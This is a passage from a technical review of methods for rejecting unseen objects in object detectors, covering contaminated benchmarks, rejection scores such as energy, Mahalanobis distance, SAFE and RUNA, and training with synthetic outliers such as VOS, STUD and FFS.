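To fix the problem, He and colleagues suggest labelling every unseen object that a detector might find in the known set. Alternatively, testers could treat any box that does not match a labelled object as unknown. This would be much less work, but the unknown detections would then include boxes on carpets and correct boxes on known objects that an annotator forgot to label.

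The third reason He and colleagues give for high FPR95 values is that some known objects look unusual. VOC's "bird" category, for example, includes birds with rare shapes or colours, which rejection methods often score very poorly, sometimes worse than most unseen objects. When they removed such outliers from the known set, FPR95 on OpenImages fell from 53.8 to 44.7 percent for a nearest-neighbour method, which measures the distance to the most similar known examples. It fell from 71.6 to 68.0 percent for softmax confidence and stayed at about 93 percent for the energy score.

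Removing these birds is not a correction in the same sense as removing camels, because a strange-looking bird is still a bird and a detector in use has to accept it. The way He and colleagues chose the outliers also probably favoured some methods. They used distances between feature vectors, so the objects they removed were likely to be ones that the nearest-neighbour method scored badly. However, the Mahalanobis distance improved by only half a point. He and colleagues recommend reporting results both with and without outliers. The results with outliers seem the better guide to how a system will perform, since it will encounter unusual birds in use.

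### The same fault in image classification

Some of the unknown sets used to test image classifiers are much more contaminated. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) examined 400 random images from each of 12 unknown sets for classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. After unclear cases were left out, the share of images that contained a known object ranged from 2.5 percent in a set of plant photographs to 59.5 percent in Places, a set of scenes. In a set drawn from OpenImages it was 4.9 percent, similar to the 5.6 percent that He and colleagues found in the benchmark for detectors.

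Bitterwolf and colleagues divide the errors into two groups. In "categorical" contamination, a category in the unknown set overlaps with a known class, as "hayfield" does with "hay". In "incidental" contamination, a known object appears in a picture of something else, such as a plane in a picture of the sky. The houseplants in the VOC version's unknown sets are categorical errors, while a table under a pizza is an incidental one. Comparing lists of categories can reveal categorical errors, but finding incidental ones requires looking at the pictures.

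In one of their examples, contamination penalises the better model. A photograph shows a flying fox, an unseen animal, with oranges, a known class, in the background. A strong classifier recognises the oranges with enough confidence that the method accepts the image, which the test counts as an error. A weaker classifier mistakes the flying fox for a squirrel monkey, but with such low confidence that the method rejects the image, which the test counts as a success.

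Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the images containing known objects from four of the samples and recalculated FPR95 for one classifier. On Species, a set of animals, plants and fungi, FPR95 fell by 25.6 percentage points for softmax confidence and by 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis distance. On Places it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. The Mahalanobis distance, the better method, improved more, as the formula would predict. Before cleaning, more than 85 percent of one strong method's supposed errors on Species were images that contained known objects.

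The researchers then built a new unknown set called NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), which has 5,879 images in 64 categories. They inspected every image themselves and displayed a classifier's five most likely labels beside it to remind them of the 1,000 known classes. They left out anything ambiguous. For example, they would not count a Sumatran orangutan as unseen, because only one of the several names for ImageNet's "orangutan" class refers specifically to the Bornean species.

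In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) compared contaminated and cleaned sets more broadly. They tested one large classifier with 21 rejection methods and reported the best result for each set. The best FPR95 averaged 22.6 percent across 11 older unknown sets, ranging from 1.2 to 48.2 percent. It was 12.2 percent on a combined set of 2,715 images left from Bitterwolf and colleagues' samples after cleaning, and 16.9 percent on NINCO.

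Part of the drop from 22.6 to 12.2 percent comes from a change in the mix of images. The cleanest of the older sets, such as the plant photographs, were among the easiest and contributed the most images to the combined set. Weighting each set's result by its approximate contribution lowers the average from 22.6 to about 20 percent. The remaining drop of roughly eight points probably comes from removing known objects.

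These results also cast doubt on the assumption that methods accept 95 percent of the known objects in an unknown set. If they did, the lowest possible FPR95 on Places would be about 57 percent, because 59.5 percent of its images contain known objects. But Rozumnyi and colleagues measured 25.3 percent. Even if every accepted image contained a known object, the method would have accepted only about 43 percent of the images that contain one. Many of these objects are probably small, partly hidden or in the background.

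For detectors, 95 percent is more plausible than for classifiers, though it may still be too high. A classifier gives one score to the whole picture, while a detector scores each object separately, so a known object in the background affects FPR95 only if the detector has found it with a confidence above the detection threshold. Even so, a hand at the edge of a picture is an unusual example of a person and may get a low rejection score.

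The correction depends heavily on this assumption. If 13 percent of the objects are known and the reported FPR95 is 47.5 percent, the corrected value is 40 percent when the method accepts 95 percent of the known objects, 44 percent when it accepts 70 percent, and 47 percent when it accepts half. If the method accepted known objects less often than unseen ones, contamination would make the reported FPR95 lower than the true value.

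### Unseen objects hidden in ImageNet

Rozumnyi and colleagues built Fi-ImageNet-1k from unseen objects that they found in the known set itself. An earlier project had relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 of them without a known class. Two annotators examined each of these 2,597 images with help from a language model's description, reverse image search and pictures of similar known classes. When they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and the three had to reach a consensus.

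The new annotators confirmed that 655 of the images showed an identifiable object from outside the 1,000 classes and no known object. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. Another 962 images contained a known class, and 980 remained ambiguous. Of the 474 images that earlier annotators had said contained no ImageNet class, the new annotators confirmed only 205 and found a known object in 197. Careful manual inspection can therefore leave many errors, which matters for benchmarks that have no other safeguard.

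The 655 images make up 1.3 percent of the validation set, so their effect on the acceptance threshold is limited. A method is allowed to reject 2,500 of the 50,000 images. If it rejected 35 percent of the hidden unseen objects, as the best method did with the large classifier, they would account for about 230 of those rejections. The problem appears more serious in the VOC photographs, where unseen objects made up as much as 5.6 percent of the objects that He and colleagues counted.

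These images are much harder to reject as unknown than those in the other unknown sets. The best FPR95 with the large classifier was 65.0 percent, almost four times as high as on NINCO. The set has only 655 images, but the standard error is at most about two points, so chance cannot explain the difference.

This test is hard because of how its images were selected, whereas removing contamination made the older tests easier. ImageNet's annotators had wrongly labelled each of the 655 images as a known class, so most look very much like one. More than half show a close relative of the class on the original label, such as a different breed or a related species. How hard a clean test is therefore depends on how closely its unseen objects resemble the known ones.

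### Cleaned test sets for detectors

He and colleagues also created two new unknown sets for detectors, each with 1,000 photographs from OpenImages. One contains objects similar to the known classes. The other contains very different objects, as well as scenes with no recognisable object. To keep known objects out, they gave the names of the known classes to YOLOE, an open-vocabulary detector, and discarded any photograph in which it found one with a confidence of at least 0.25. Their procedure also includes an optional human check.

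This filter can remove the photographs that are most useful for the test. If YOLOE mistakes a zebra for a horse, the filter discards the photograph, even though other detectors would probably make the same mistake. It may also keep photographs containing known objects that YOLOE misses. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that a clean and difficult test needs manual checking, because an automatic filter would have to solve the same problem that the test poses. Montoya and colleagues inspected their photographs manually and also sorted the VOC version's unknown images by similarity to the known classes.

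Published results do not show clearly whether cleaning made the original benchmark easier for detectors. The driving version allows the most direct comparison, because Montoya and colleagues only removed photographs from it and used the models that Du and colleagues had released. For VOS, FPR95 on OpenImages rose from 35.5 percent before cleaning to 38.5 percent after it, whereas He and colleagues' audit would suggest a fall. But FPR95 on COCO rose more, from 44.3 to 49.1 percent, although cleaning had removed only seven of 1,880 photographs. Removing so few is very unlikely to explain a rise of almost five points. The rise probably comes from other differences between the two experiments, such as the use of a single released model instead of an average over three training runs. To isolate the effect of cleaning, researchers would have to score the same boxes from the same detector with and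 without the contaminated photographs, as He and colleagues did for OpenImages.

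## Scores that separate known from unseen objects in a trained detector

Many methods for rejecting unseen objects leave the trained detector unchanged and add a rejection score to each box. The simplest scores use only the logits. Others use the feature vector from which the logits are computed, earlier layers of the network, or a second model trained on other data.

### Softmax confidence and the energy score

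The standard baseline is the maximum softmax probability, the largest p_k. In Faster R-CNN this is normally the detector's confidence score, so rejecting boxes with low values amounts to raising the detection threshold.

The energy score also uses the logits, but it keeps their absolute size. Du and colleagues define energy with a minus sign, so that known objects have low energy. With the sign reversed, so that a higher score means more likely known, the score is

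S = log(exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K)).

The sum in the energy score covers only the known classes. Suppose a detector has four known classes and, for simplicity, no background class. It gives one box the logits 6, 2, 1 and 1 and another box 16, 12, 11 and 11. Both boxes have a softmax confidence of 0.97 because the gaps between their logits are the same, but their energy scores are 6.03 and 16.03.

The energy score lies between the highest logit and the highest logit plus log K. For VOC's 20 classes, log K is about 3, so the score behaves much like the highest logit.

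Du and colleagues justify the score by treating exp(f_k) as proportional to the joint probability of the object's appearance and class k. Summing over the classes gives the probability of the appearance alone, which should be low for an unfamiliar object. But ordinary training does not enforce this. The loss depends only on the softmax outputs, so adding 10 to every logit for one horse and nothing for another would not change it. The score therefore works only to the extent that unseen objects happen to get lower logits. Under Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis, unseen objects activate fewer of the features the network has learned, which is a reason to expect lower logits.

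ODIN, as Du and colleagues applied it to detectors, consists of temperature scaling alone. They set the change to the image to zero because they could not compute the necessary gradients through the step that crops each region. They used a temperature of 1,000, at which the highest softmax output is approximately

(1/K) × (1 + (f_max − f_mean)/1000).

ODIN therefore ranks boxes by how far the highest logit exceeds the average logit. This gap is 3.5 for both boxes in the example, so ODIN cannot distinguish them either. Its ranking can differ from ordinary softmax confidence, which depends mostly on the gap between the highest logit and the next-highest ones.

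### Distances between feature vectors

The Mahalanobis distance compares a box's feature vector z with the average feature vector μ_k of each known class in the training data. The rejection score is

S = −min_k (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k),

where Σ is a covariance matrix that all classes share. It describes how much, and in which directions, training vectors vary around their class average. Multiplying by its inverse makes a deviation count for more in directions where known objects vary little. With a variance of 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another, a deviation of 2 units in the first direction contributes 2²/4 = 1, while a deviation of 1 unit in the second contributes 1²/0.25 = 4.

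This score works well if each class forms a single cloud and all the clouds have a similar shape, but real classes may not meet these conditions. If flying birds and perched birds form two separate clouds, the average for "bird" lies in the gap between them, and an unseen object that falls into the gap gets a high score.

The nearest-neighbour score avoids this problem because it doesn't use class averages. It is the negative of the distance from z to the k-th closest training vector, so an object between the two clouds of bird vectors gets a low score. Wilson, Fischer and colleagues (2022), in *SAFE*, used k = 100 and the features from the layer just before the logits.

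### The baselines of 2022

The table gives FPR95 in percent for Faster R-CNN on the VOS benchmark. The nearest-neighbour results come from Wilson and colleagues, and the others come from Du and colleagues.

| Score | VOC known, COCO unknown | VOC known, OpenImages unknown | BDD100K known, COCO unknown | BDD100K known, OpenImages unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 70.99 | 73.13 | 80.94 | 79.04 |
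| ODIN (temperature only) | 59.82 | 63.14 | 62.85 | 58.92 |
| Energy | 56.89 | 58.69 | 60.06 | 54.97 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 96.46 | 96.27 | 57.66 | 60.16 |
| Nearest neighbour | 54.50 | 55.73 | 47.28 | 44.50 |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but later papers still use them for comparison. Even at the best figure, about half of the unknown detections are accepted as known. ODIN outperforms softmax confidence entirely because of its temperature scaling.

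The Mahalanobis distance is at chance level on VOC, but its AUROC is slightly better than guessing, at 59.25 percent on COCO and 57.42 percent on OpenImages. Known detections tend to be closer to a class average than unknown ones. However, the farthest 5 percent of known detections, which determine the acceptance threshold, are about as far out as the most distant unknown ones.

### Why the Mahalanobis distance failed on VOC

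Montoya and colleagues repeated the test on their cleaned and enlarged sets, using the detector that Du and colleagues had released, and measured an FPR95 between 94.6 and 95.9 percent. Known objects in the unknown sets therefore do not explain the high rate. The version retrained with VOS did no better.

A lack of information in the features is also an unlikely cause, because the nearest-neighbour score uses features from the same depth in the network and reaches about 55 percent. This suggests that class averages and a shared covariance summarise the features poorly. The comparison is imperfect because different teams calculated the two results.

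VOC's list of classes cannot fully explain the failure either. When Montoya and colleagues trained RT-DETR on VOC, the Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 10.8 to 42.4 percent on the same four cleaned sets. Wu and colleagues also got much better results, 50.0 and 56.4 percent, with a Faster R-CNN trained on VOC, but they had fine-tuned it on additional photographs of unseen objects, which may have changed its features. The failure therefore seems to depend on how a particular detector arranges its features.

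One possible cause is the inverse covariance. It magnifies directions in which the training vectors hardly vary, and a slightly unusual bird might deviate a long way in one of them. A direct test would remove these directions and leave everything else unchanged. Montoya and colleagues come close to this test with LaRD, a group of scores that keep only the main directions of variation. LaRD had an FPR95 of 81.7 to 89.2 percent on the VOC detector, which is better than chance but poor. Its features also come from a different layer, and the reported results are the best of three scores, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the covariance.

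On the driving data, the Mahalanobis distance does about as well as the energy score, perhaps because many COCO photographs show animals, meals or rooms and look nothing like a road. Montoya and colleagues compared the collections using CLIP, a vision-language model, and found BDD100K less similar to its unknown sets than VOC is. LaRD's FPR95 on the driving detector was only 15.8 percent for COCO and 8.6 percent for OpenImages.

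If this explanation is right, part of the good result comes from recognising that a photograph was not taken on a road, which would help little with a moose on a road. A test with unseen objects photographed from a car would show how much of the result remains.

### SAFE

Wilson and colleagues attach a small network to a trained Faster R-CNN. This network learns to produce the rejection score from features inside the backbone, whereas the scores above use only the last layers. The method needs no photographs of unseen objects.

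SAFE takes features from four layers of the backbone. Each has a convolution on a residual connection, followed directly by batch normalisation. A residual connection carries a block's input past the block and adds it to the output. SAFE uses these connections because they help preserve differences between inputs, so an unseen object is less likely to end up with the same features as a known one.

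Batch normalisation subtracts an average from each activation and divides the result by a standard deviation, both calculated from the training data. If the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.5, an activation of 3 becomes 2 and an activation of 6 becomes 8. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier work on classifiers in which unseen data caused abnormally high activations through batch normalisation. This fits poorly with Dietterich and Guyer's finding that unseen objects activate familiar features less, although the two findings may apply to different layers. SAFE does not depend on either finding, because its small network can learn from activations that are too low or too high.

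The training has four steps:

1. The detector processes a training photograph and draws its boxes.
2. A program makes an altered copy of the photograph, x′ = x + ε · sign(∇_x J), where J is the detector's loss. Every pixel value moves by ε in the direction that increases the loss.
3. For each box, the program cuts the matching area out of the four feature maps, for both the original and the altered photograph. It reduces each area to a vector and joins the four vectors into one.
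4. The small network, which has three layers, learns to tell the vectors of original objects from those of altered ones.

In use, the network scores every box on the assumption that unseen objects resemble altered known objects more than unaltered ones. This assumption may not hold, since a giraffe in a sharp photograph, for example, has none of the artificial noise that the network learned to recognise. Evidence for the method therefore has to come from tests.

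| Backbone | VOC known, COCO unknown | VOC known, OpenImages unknown | BDD100K known, COCO unknown | BDD100K known, OpenImages unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 47.40 | 20.06 | 32.56 | 16.04 |
| RegNetX-4.0 | 36.32 | 17.69 | 21.69 | 13.98 |

These FPR95 values are averages over five training runs of the small network. Most are far better than the 2022 baselines. The weakest is for VOC and COCO with ResNet-50, the backbone used for the baselines. There, SAFE's FPR95 is practically equal to VOS's 47.53 percent, and its AUROC of 80.30 percent is lower than the 83.45 percent of plain softmax confidence.

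With the VOC detector, SAFE's FPR95 is more than twice as high on COCO as on OpenImages, whereas the baselines' scores differ by less than four points between the two datasets. SAFE's small network learned from altered pixels, so it may be reacting partly to how the photographs were resized or compressed. Saving all the known and unknown photographs at the same size and quality before the test would help check this.

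The evidence for the choice of layers is also stronger with OpenImages as the unknown set than with COCO. With OpenImages, the four chosen layers had an FPR95 of 20.06 percent, compared with 24.82 percent for the 12 other residual connections and 26.73 percent for a combination of 60 layers. Random selections of 16 other layers averaged 66.10 percent. With COCO, the chosen layers' FPR95 was only about one point lower than that of the 12 residual connections or the 60 layers, well within the standard deviation of 3.8 points between runs. The chosen layers' AUROC was slightly worse.

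The size of the alteration matters less. For ResNet-50, Wilson and colleagues got good results with ε between about 4 and 8, and used 8. But they plotted these results for the benchmark's own unknown sets, so it is uncertain whether the same range would suit other unseen objects.

### RUNA

*RUNA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP to check the detector's boxes. CLIP has separate encoders for images and text, which give matching pairs similar vectors. RUNA turns each known class k into a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" and compares the vector v of each box with the vector t_k of each phrase. The rejection score is the highest cosine similarity, max_k cos(v, t_k).

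Summing the similarities to all classes worked poorly on VOC because CLIP's similarities differ little between matching and non-matching names. Suppose a horse has a similarity of 0.30 with "horse" and 0.20 with each of the 19 other names, while a giraffe has 0.22 with all 20. The sums are 4.10 for the horse and 4.40 for the giraffe, so the sum wrongly ranks the giraffe as more likely to be known. Using only the highest similarity, 0.30 for the horse and 0.22 for the giraffe, gives the correct order.

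RUNA encodes each box twice. One image encoder receives only the area inside the box, and the other receives the whole photograph, with a slight blur to emphasise the object. RUNA then weights the two results equally. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tune the final projection layer of the box encoder on ten labelled examples of each known class, which is 200 boxes for VOC. They do not change the detector.

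The table shows the contribution of each part. Each cell gives FPR95 in percent with OpenImages and then COCO as the unknown set.

| Parts used | VOC known | BDD100K known |
|---|---|---|
| Box only | 42.75 / 55.26 | 58.09 / 62.17 |
| Whole photograph only | 39.22 / 52.49 | 31.78 / 39.24 |
| Both | 38.97 / 51.37 | 29.42 / 36.96 |
| Box only, fine-tuned | 30.76 / 34.31 | 15.71 / 22.14 |
| Both, fine-tuned (RUNA) | 26.07 / 30.67 | 9.95 / 16.85 |

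RUNA has a lower FPR95 than SAFE in three of the four tests, whichever backbone SAFE uses, but SAFE does better in the test with VOC and OpenImages. Zhang and colleagues report an advantage of 16.73 points for RUNA with VOC and COCO, but they compare it only with the ResNet-50 version of SAFE. RUNA's advantage over the RegNetX version is less than six points.

Before fine-tuning, the whole photograph gives better results than the box alone, especially on the driving data, where it lowers FPR95 by 23 to 26 points. This supports the suspicion that the driving version of the benchmark partly tests whether a method can recognise a road scene. The blur in the whole photograph complicates the comparison because it also hints at which object to judge. After fine-tuning, the box alone does better than the whole photograph did before fine-tuning, so RUNA's results do not depend only on the scene.

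RUNA needs much more computation than the simpler scores. Zhang and colleagues measured 83.8 milliseconds for one image and 410.4 milliseconds for ten with only the box encoder, while Wu and colleagues report that a nearest-neighbour filter adds 0.30 milliseconds. A much larger version of CLIP took 533.3 milliseconds for one image and improved FPR95 by only 0.7 to 2.1 points.

### Categories seen in pretraining

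Most of the benchmark's "unseen" categories were probably not new to CLIP. Zebras, giraffes and pizzas are common in captioned pictures on the internet. They count as unseen only because the detector's training list does not include them.

RUNA does not use the names of these categories, so it compares a zebra with "horse" and "cow" but not with "zebra". But if a model has learned from captions to separate zebras from horses, a zebra's similarity to "horse" may be lower as a result. A detector trained only on VOC has not been trained to make this distinction.

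The comparison with the energy score is therefore uneven, but the difference is one of degree, because few detectors in these tests have learned from VOC alone. Developers usually start with a backbone already trained on ImageNet, whose 1,000 categories include zebras. CLIP was trained on far more categories, with captions that connect them to words.

A practical system can legitimately use what CLIP learned in training. If CLIP helps a car's software avoid labelling a moose as a pedestrian, it doesn't matter that CLIP was trained on pictures of moose. But RUNA's low FPR95 doesn't show that it would reject a truly novel object, such as a newly designed vehicle or a rare machine part, because the benchmark contains too few objects of this kind. Better tests would use objects that first appeared after CLIP's training data was collected, or a version of CLIP trained without pictures of the test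 categories.

Pretraining on such categories does not solve the problem by itself either. Without fine-tuning, RUNA accepts about half of the unknown detections with VOC and COCO, and Miller and colleagues found that open-vocabulary detectors often mislabel objects that probably appeared in their pretraining data.

### Why scores transfer poorly to YOLO

The energy score works much better than softmax confidence on Faster R-CNN, but worse on YOLO. Montoya and colleagues tested three detectors trained on VOC. The table gives the range of FPR95 across their four cleaned unknown sets.

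| Detector | Softmax confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 87.9–90.4 | 45.5–57.9 |
| YOLOv8 | 64.0–74.4 | 91.3–96.1 |
| RT-DETR | 21.7–79.0 | 92.6–97.7 |

In YOLO and RT-DETR, the energy score probably adds almost no information beyond the confidence that the detector has already used to select its boxes. These detectors compute each class's confidence with its own sigmoid, and training pushes the logits of absent classes far below zero. The highest logit therefore dominates the energy score, and that same logit determines the confidence.

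FPR95 is especially sensitive to this. Suppose a YOLO detector discards boxes with a confidence below 0.25, and more than 5 percent of the remaining known detections have a confidence between 0.25 and 0.30. If a score rises with confidence, any cutoff that keeps 95 percent of the known detections must then also keep every box above 0.30, which may include nearly all the unknown ones. Faster R-CNN selects boxes by softmax confidence, so that score has the same problem there. This would explain why the two scores swap ranks, though the explanation is inferred from the formulas, not from an experiment.

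A softmax over YOLO's logits adds information beyond the sigmoid confidence. Suppose a horse has logits of 2, −6 and −7 for horse, cow and car, and a giraffe has 2, 1 and −7. The sigmoid gives both a confidence of 0.88 for "horse". Softmax gives 0.9995 for the horse and 0.73 for the giraffe, because "cow" is also plausible for the giraffe. The energy score is 2.00 for the horse and 2.31 for the giraffe, so it ranks the giraffe as more likely known.

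Results from Wu and colleagues fit this explanation. For YOLOv10, with VOC as known data and OpenImages as unknown data, FPR95 was 92.2 percent for the highest logit, 93.1 percent for energy and 71.6 percent for softmax confidence. A sigmoid does not change the order of the logits, so ranking these boxes by YOLO's own sigmoid confidence should also give an FPR95 of about 92 percent.

Scores based on features are hard to apply to YOLOv8. Faster R-CNN computes one feature vector for each region, but YOLOv8 has no final fully connected layer and no feature vector that belongs to a single box. For this reason, Montoya and colleagues write that they could test only three scores on YOLOv8, all based on its outputs. Yet one of their tables lists a Mahalanobis result for YOLOv8 on the driving data, with an FPR95 of 7.8 percent on COCO and 1.3 percent on OpenImages. This result probably belongs to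 LaRD, which has no entry for YOLOv8 in that table and can use a Mahalanobis distance on features from an earlier layer. It is therefore weak evidence that the ordinary Mahalanobis distance works on YOLO.

The nearest-neighbour score, unlike some others, did not get worse on YOLO. Its FPR95 was 53.8 percent in Wu and colleagues' test of YOLOv10, close to the 55.7 percent that Wilson and colleagues measured for Faster R-CNN. BAM, another feature-based method, reached 53.1 percent. Wu and colleagues describe the general pattern inconsistently. In their introduction, they say an earlier study found a substantial drop in performance from Faster R-CNN to YOLO, but in their review of related work they call the YOLO results considerably superior.

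Scores designed for image classifiers can also perform poorly on Faster R-CNN itself. ReAct limits unusually large activations before the network computes its logits, and DICE removes the less important weights. On the cleaned COCO photographs that are less similar to VOC, Montoya and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 56.2 percent for plain energy, 82.5 percent for ReAct, 76.7 percent for DICE and 94.8 percent for the two together. An engineer who changes the detector therefore has to test the rejection score again, even if the training data and known classes stay the same.

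## Training detectors to reject unseen objects

The energy score depends on the overall size of the logits, which ordinary training does not control. Several teams have therefore added training examples that stand in for unseen objects. Most use these examples to improve the rejection score, while Wu and colleagues use them to stop the detector from drawing boxes around unseen objects.

### How VOS works

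VOS stands for "virtual outlier synthesis". Du and colleagues create artificial outliers as feature vectors instead of images, because a vector of 1,024 numbers is much easier to model than a photograph. For a VOC detector, the procedure is as follows:

1. The detector trains in the ordinary way for 12,000 of its 18,000 iterations, so that the feature vectors of different classes have time to separate.
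2. The program keeps the latest 1,000 feature vectors of each known class. From these it calculates an average μ_k for each class k and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, and updates both as training continues.
3. For each class, it draws 10,000 random vectors from a Gaussian distribution with average μ_k and covariance Σ. It keeps only the least likely one as an artificial outlier.
4. It calculates the energy E = −log Σ_k w_k exp(f_k) of the real objects and of the outliers. The weights w_k are learned, to allow for classes with few examples.
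5. A small network φ with 512 hidden neurons turns the energy into a rejection score, p = 1/(1 + exp(φ(E))).
6. An extra loss of −log p for each real object and −log(1 − p) for each outlier, multiplied by 0.1, joins the detector's ordinary loss.

Suppose an outlier starts with a rejection score of 0.8. Its loss is −log 0.2, or 1.61. If training lowers the score to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.11. Real objects have the opposite incentive, so their scores rise towards 1. (The VOS paper also gives an idealised loss made of indicator functions, but with the signs reversed. Minimising that version would give the outliers low energy, which contradicts the paper's text and the loss above.)

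In use, the detector computes p for every box and rejects boxes whose p is below the acceptance threshold. The network φ receives only the energy. If its output always increases with the energy, p ranks boxes in the same order as the energy does. Because FPR95 depends only on this order, any improvement in FPR95 must then come from changes to the detector's logits and the weights w_k.

The table compares VOS with the energy score of an ordinary detector. It gives FPR95 in percent, with standard deviations over three training runs for VOS.

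| Training and backbone | VOC known, COCO unknown | VOC known, OpenImages unknown | BDD100K known, COCO unknown | BDD100K known, OpenImages unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ResNet-50 | 56.89 | 58.69 | 60.06 | 54.97 |
| VOS, ResNet-50 | 47.53 ± 2.9 | 51.33 ± 1.6 | 44.27 ± 2.0 | 35.54 ± 1.7 |
| VOS, RegNetX-4.0 | 47.77 ± 1.1 | 48.33 ± 1.6 | 36.61 ± 0.9 | 27.24 ± 1.3 |

VOS did not make the detector worse at its main task. With ResNet-50, mAP was 48.9 on VOC and 31.3 on BDD100K, compared with 48.7 and 31.2 after ordinary training.

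### Why VOS works

Du and colleagues tried several replacements for the extra loss. This table gives FPR95 with COCO photographs as the unknown images.

| Variant | VOC known | BDD100K known |
|---|---|---|
| VOS | 47.53 | 44.27 |
| Squared hinge loss | 49.75 | 54.29 |
| Equal weights for all classes | 51.59 | 49.25 |
| Outliers as an extra class | 65.25 | 52.98 |
| No outliers, energy score | 56.89 | 60.06 |

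The most informative variant uses the same outliers as VOS but adds an extra class for them to the softmax. On VOC, this gave a worse FPR95 than training without outliers, so training with outliers does not always help.

The reason is probably that the losses constrain different things. A softmax loss, even with an extra class, depends only on the differences between logits. The VOS loss depends on the energy, so it constrains the overall size of the known-class logits.

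This explanation has limits. The extra class helped on BDD100K, and on VOC its AUROC was slightly better than the ordinary detector's (85.26 versus 83.69 percent). VOS was also only 2.2 points better than the hinge loss and 4.1 points better than equal weights on VOC. The standard deviation between training runs of VOS was 2.9 points, so these differences are weak evidence that the exact form of the loss or the class weights matter there.

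Du and colleagues also kept the VOS loss and changed the source of the outliers. With VOC as known data and COCO as unknown data, AUROC was 88.70 percent for VOS and 85.98 percent when the outliers were vectors of Gaussian noise unrelated to any class. Almost half of the improvement over the ordinary detector therefore does not require a model of the known classes. But when they made outliers by adding noise to the features of real objects, AUROC fell to 68.02 percent. These outliers were probably so close to known objects that the detector learned to reject both, which would also explain the poor results with background regions.

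A VOS outlier, the least likely of 10,000 samples, is only about 8 percent farther from the average than a typical sample. In a Gaussian with 1,024 dimensions, a typical sample lies about 32 standard units from the average, because its squared distance is a sum of 1,024 terms that average 1. The most distant of 10,000 samples lies at about 34.7 units.

In Du and colleagues' test, AUROC fell from 83.41 percent with one outlier per class to 74.33 percent with ten. The cause is unclear. The tenth most distant outlier lies at about 34.2 units, so keeping ten per class should make little difference to how extreme they are. FPR95 was erratic in the same test, at 69.72 percent with four outliers, 60.12 percent with eight and 76.25 percent with ten. The test's unknown images were VOC photographs with added speckle noise, so these numbers are not comparable with the benchmark results.

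The extra loss can make a detector worse. In another test on the noisy photographs, Du and colleagues multiplied the loss by 0.5 instead of 0.1, and mAP fell to 36.4 while FPR95 rose to 99.33 percent.

Gaussian samples were useful in training even though the Mahalanobis distance, which assumes the same Gaussian model, was useless as a rejection score on the VOC detector. The model therefore does not need to be accurate for this purpose. Artificial outliers may only have to mark some of the space outside the known classes, without resembling real unseen objects.

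Training with real photographs of unseen objects worked only slightly better. Du and colleagues trained a detector with OpenImages photographs, using the outlier exposure method of Hendrycks and colleagues, and measured an AUROC of 90.18 percent on COCO.

### Outliers from video frames

Driving videos contain many objects that nobody labelled, such as billboards, street lights and traffic cones. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Unknown-Aware Object Detection*, used them to build artificial outliers with a method called STUD. For each known object in a frame, STUD takes these steps:

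1. It picks three other frames at random, each within nine frames of the first.
2. It ranks the proposed regions in each of these frames by energy and keeps the middle fifth. Regions with low energy probably contain known objects, and those with high energy are probably plain background.
3. It measures the squared distance s_j between the encoded features of the known object and those of each remaining region j.
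4. It averages the regions' feature vectors, with weights exp(s_j) / Σ_i exp(s_i).

For squared distances of 1, 2 and 4, the weights are 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84, so the region least similar to the known object has by far the most weight in the average. The whole detector then trains with nearly the same energy loss as VOS.

STUD's known data came from videos, so its results are not comparable with those for VOS. With eight BDD100K classes as known data and COCO as unknown data, STUD had an FPR95 of 52.18 percent, compared with 78.36 percent for the energy score and 63.06 percent for the Mahalanobis distance. With a RegNetX backbone, STUD's lead almost disappeared, at 52.51 percent against 52.98 percent for CSI, a method that also trains the detector to recognise rotations.

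STUD's other unknown set came from nuImages, a collection of driving photographs, where its FPR95 was much worse, at 77.57 percent. The Mahalanobis distance also did worse there than on COCO, at 79.02 percent. This supports the suspicion that a driving detector does well on COCO partly by recognising that a photograph does not show a road. The nuImages result is probably more relevant to someone worried about a moose on a road.

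Using the outliers as an extra class failed again. This variant of STUD had an FPR95 of 84.34 percent on COCO, worse than using the energy score after ordinary training.

The comparisons behind STUD's settings used the test photographs, so its published results may be slightly optimistic. For example, keeping the middle fifth of regions gave 52.18 percent on COCO, while the fifths on either side gave 57.73 and 62.29 percent.

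### Outliers from a normalising flow

VOS chooses outliers that are unlikely for the class that generated them, but does not check whether they are likely for another class. Suppose a detector had a single feature, with an average of 0 for cats and 5 for dogs and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The least likely of 10,000 cat samples would lie about 4 units from the cat average. If it lay at +4, it would be only 1 unit from the dog average, and VOS would train the detector to reject a value that is typical of dogs.

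Kumar, Šegvić and colleagues (2023), in *Normalizing Flow based Feature Synthesis for Outlier-Aware Object Detection*, model all known classes together to avoid this. Their method, FFS, uses a normalising flow, which is a network that can run in both directions. Forwards, it turns a feature vector l into a vector z = f(l) that should follow a standard Gaussian distribution. The probability density of the feature vector is then

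p(l) = p(z) × |det J|,

where J contains the derivatives of f and corrects for how much the flow stretches or compresses the space. With a single feature and f(l) = (l − 3)/2, for example, l = 7 gives z = 2. The standard Gaussian density at 2 is 0.054 and the derivative is 0.5, so the density at l = 7 is 0.027.

FFS trains the flow to give real known objects a high density. It then draws random values of z, runs the flow backwards to get feature vectors, and keeps the least likely vector. It trains the flow and the detector together, with an energy loss like the one in VOS.

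With VOC as known data and a RegNetX backbone, FFS had an FPR95 of 44.15 percent on COCO and 45.08 percent on OpenImages. Kumar and colleagues ran VOS themselves and got 48.22 and 52.74 percent. FFS had an mAP of 51.8, slightly above the 51.35 of an ordinary detector.

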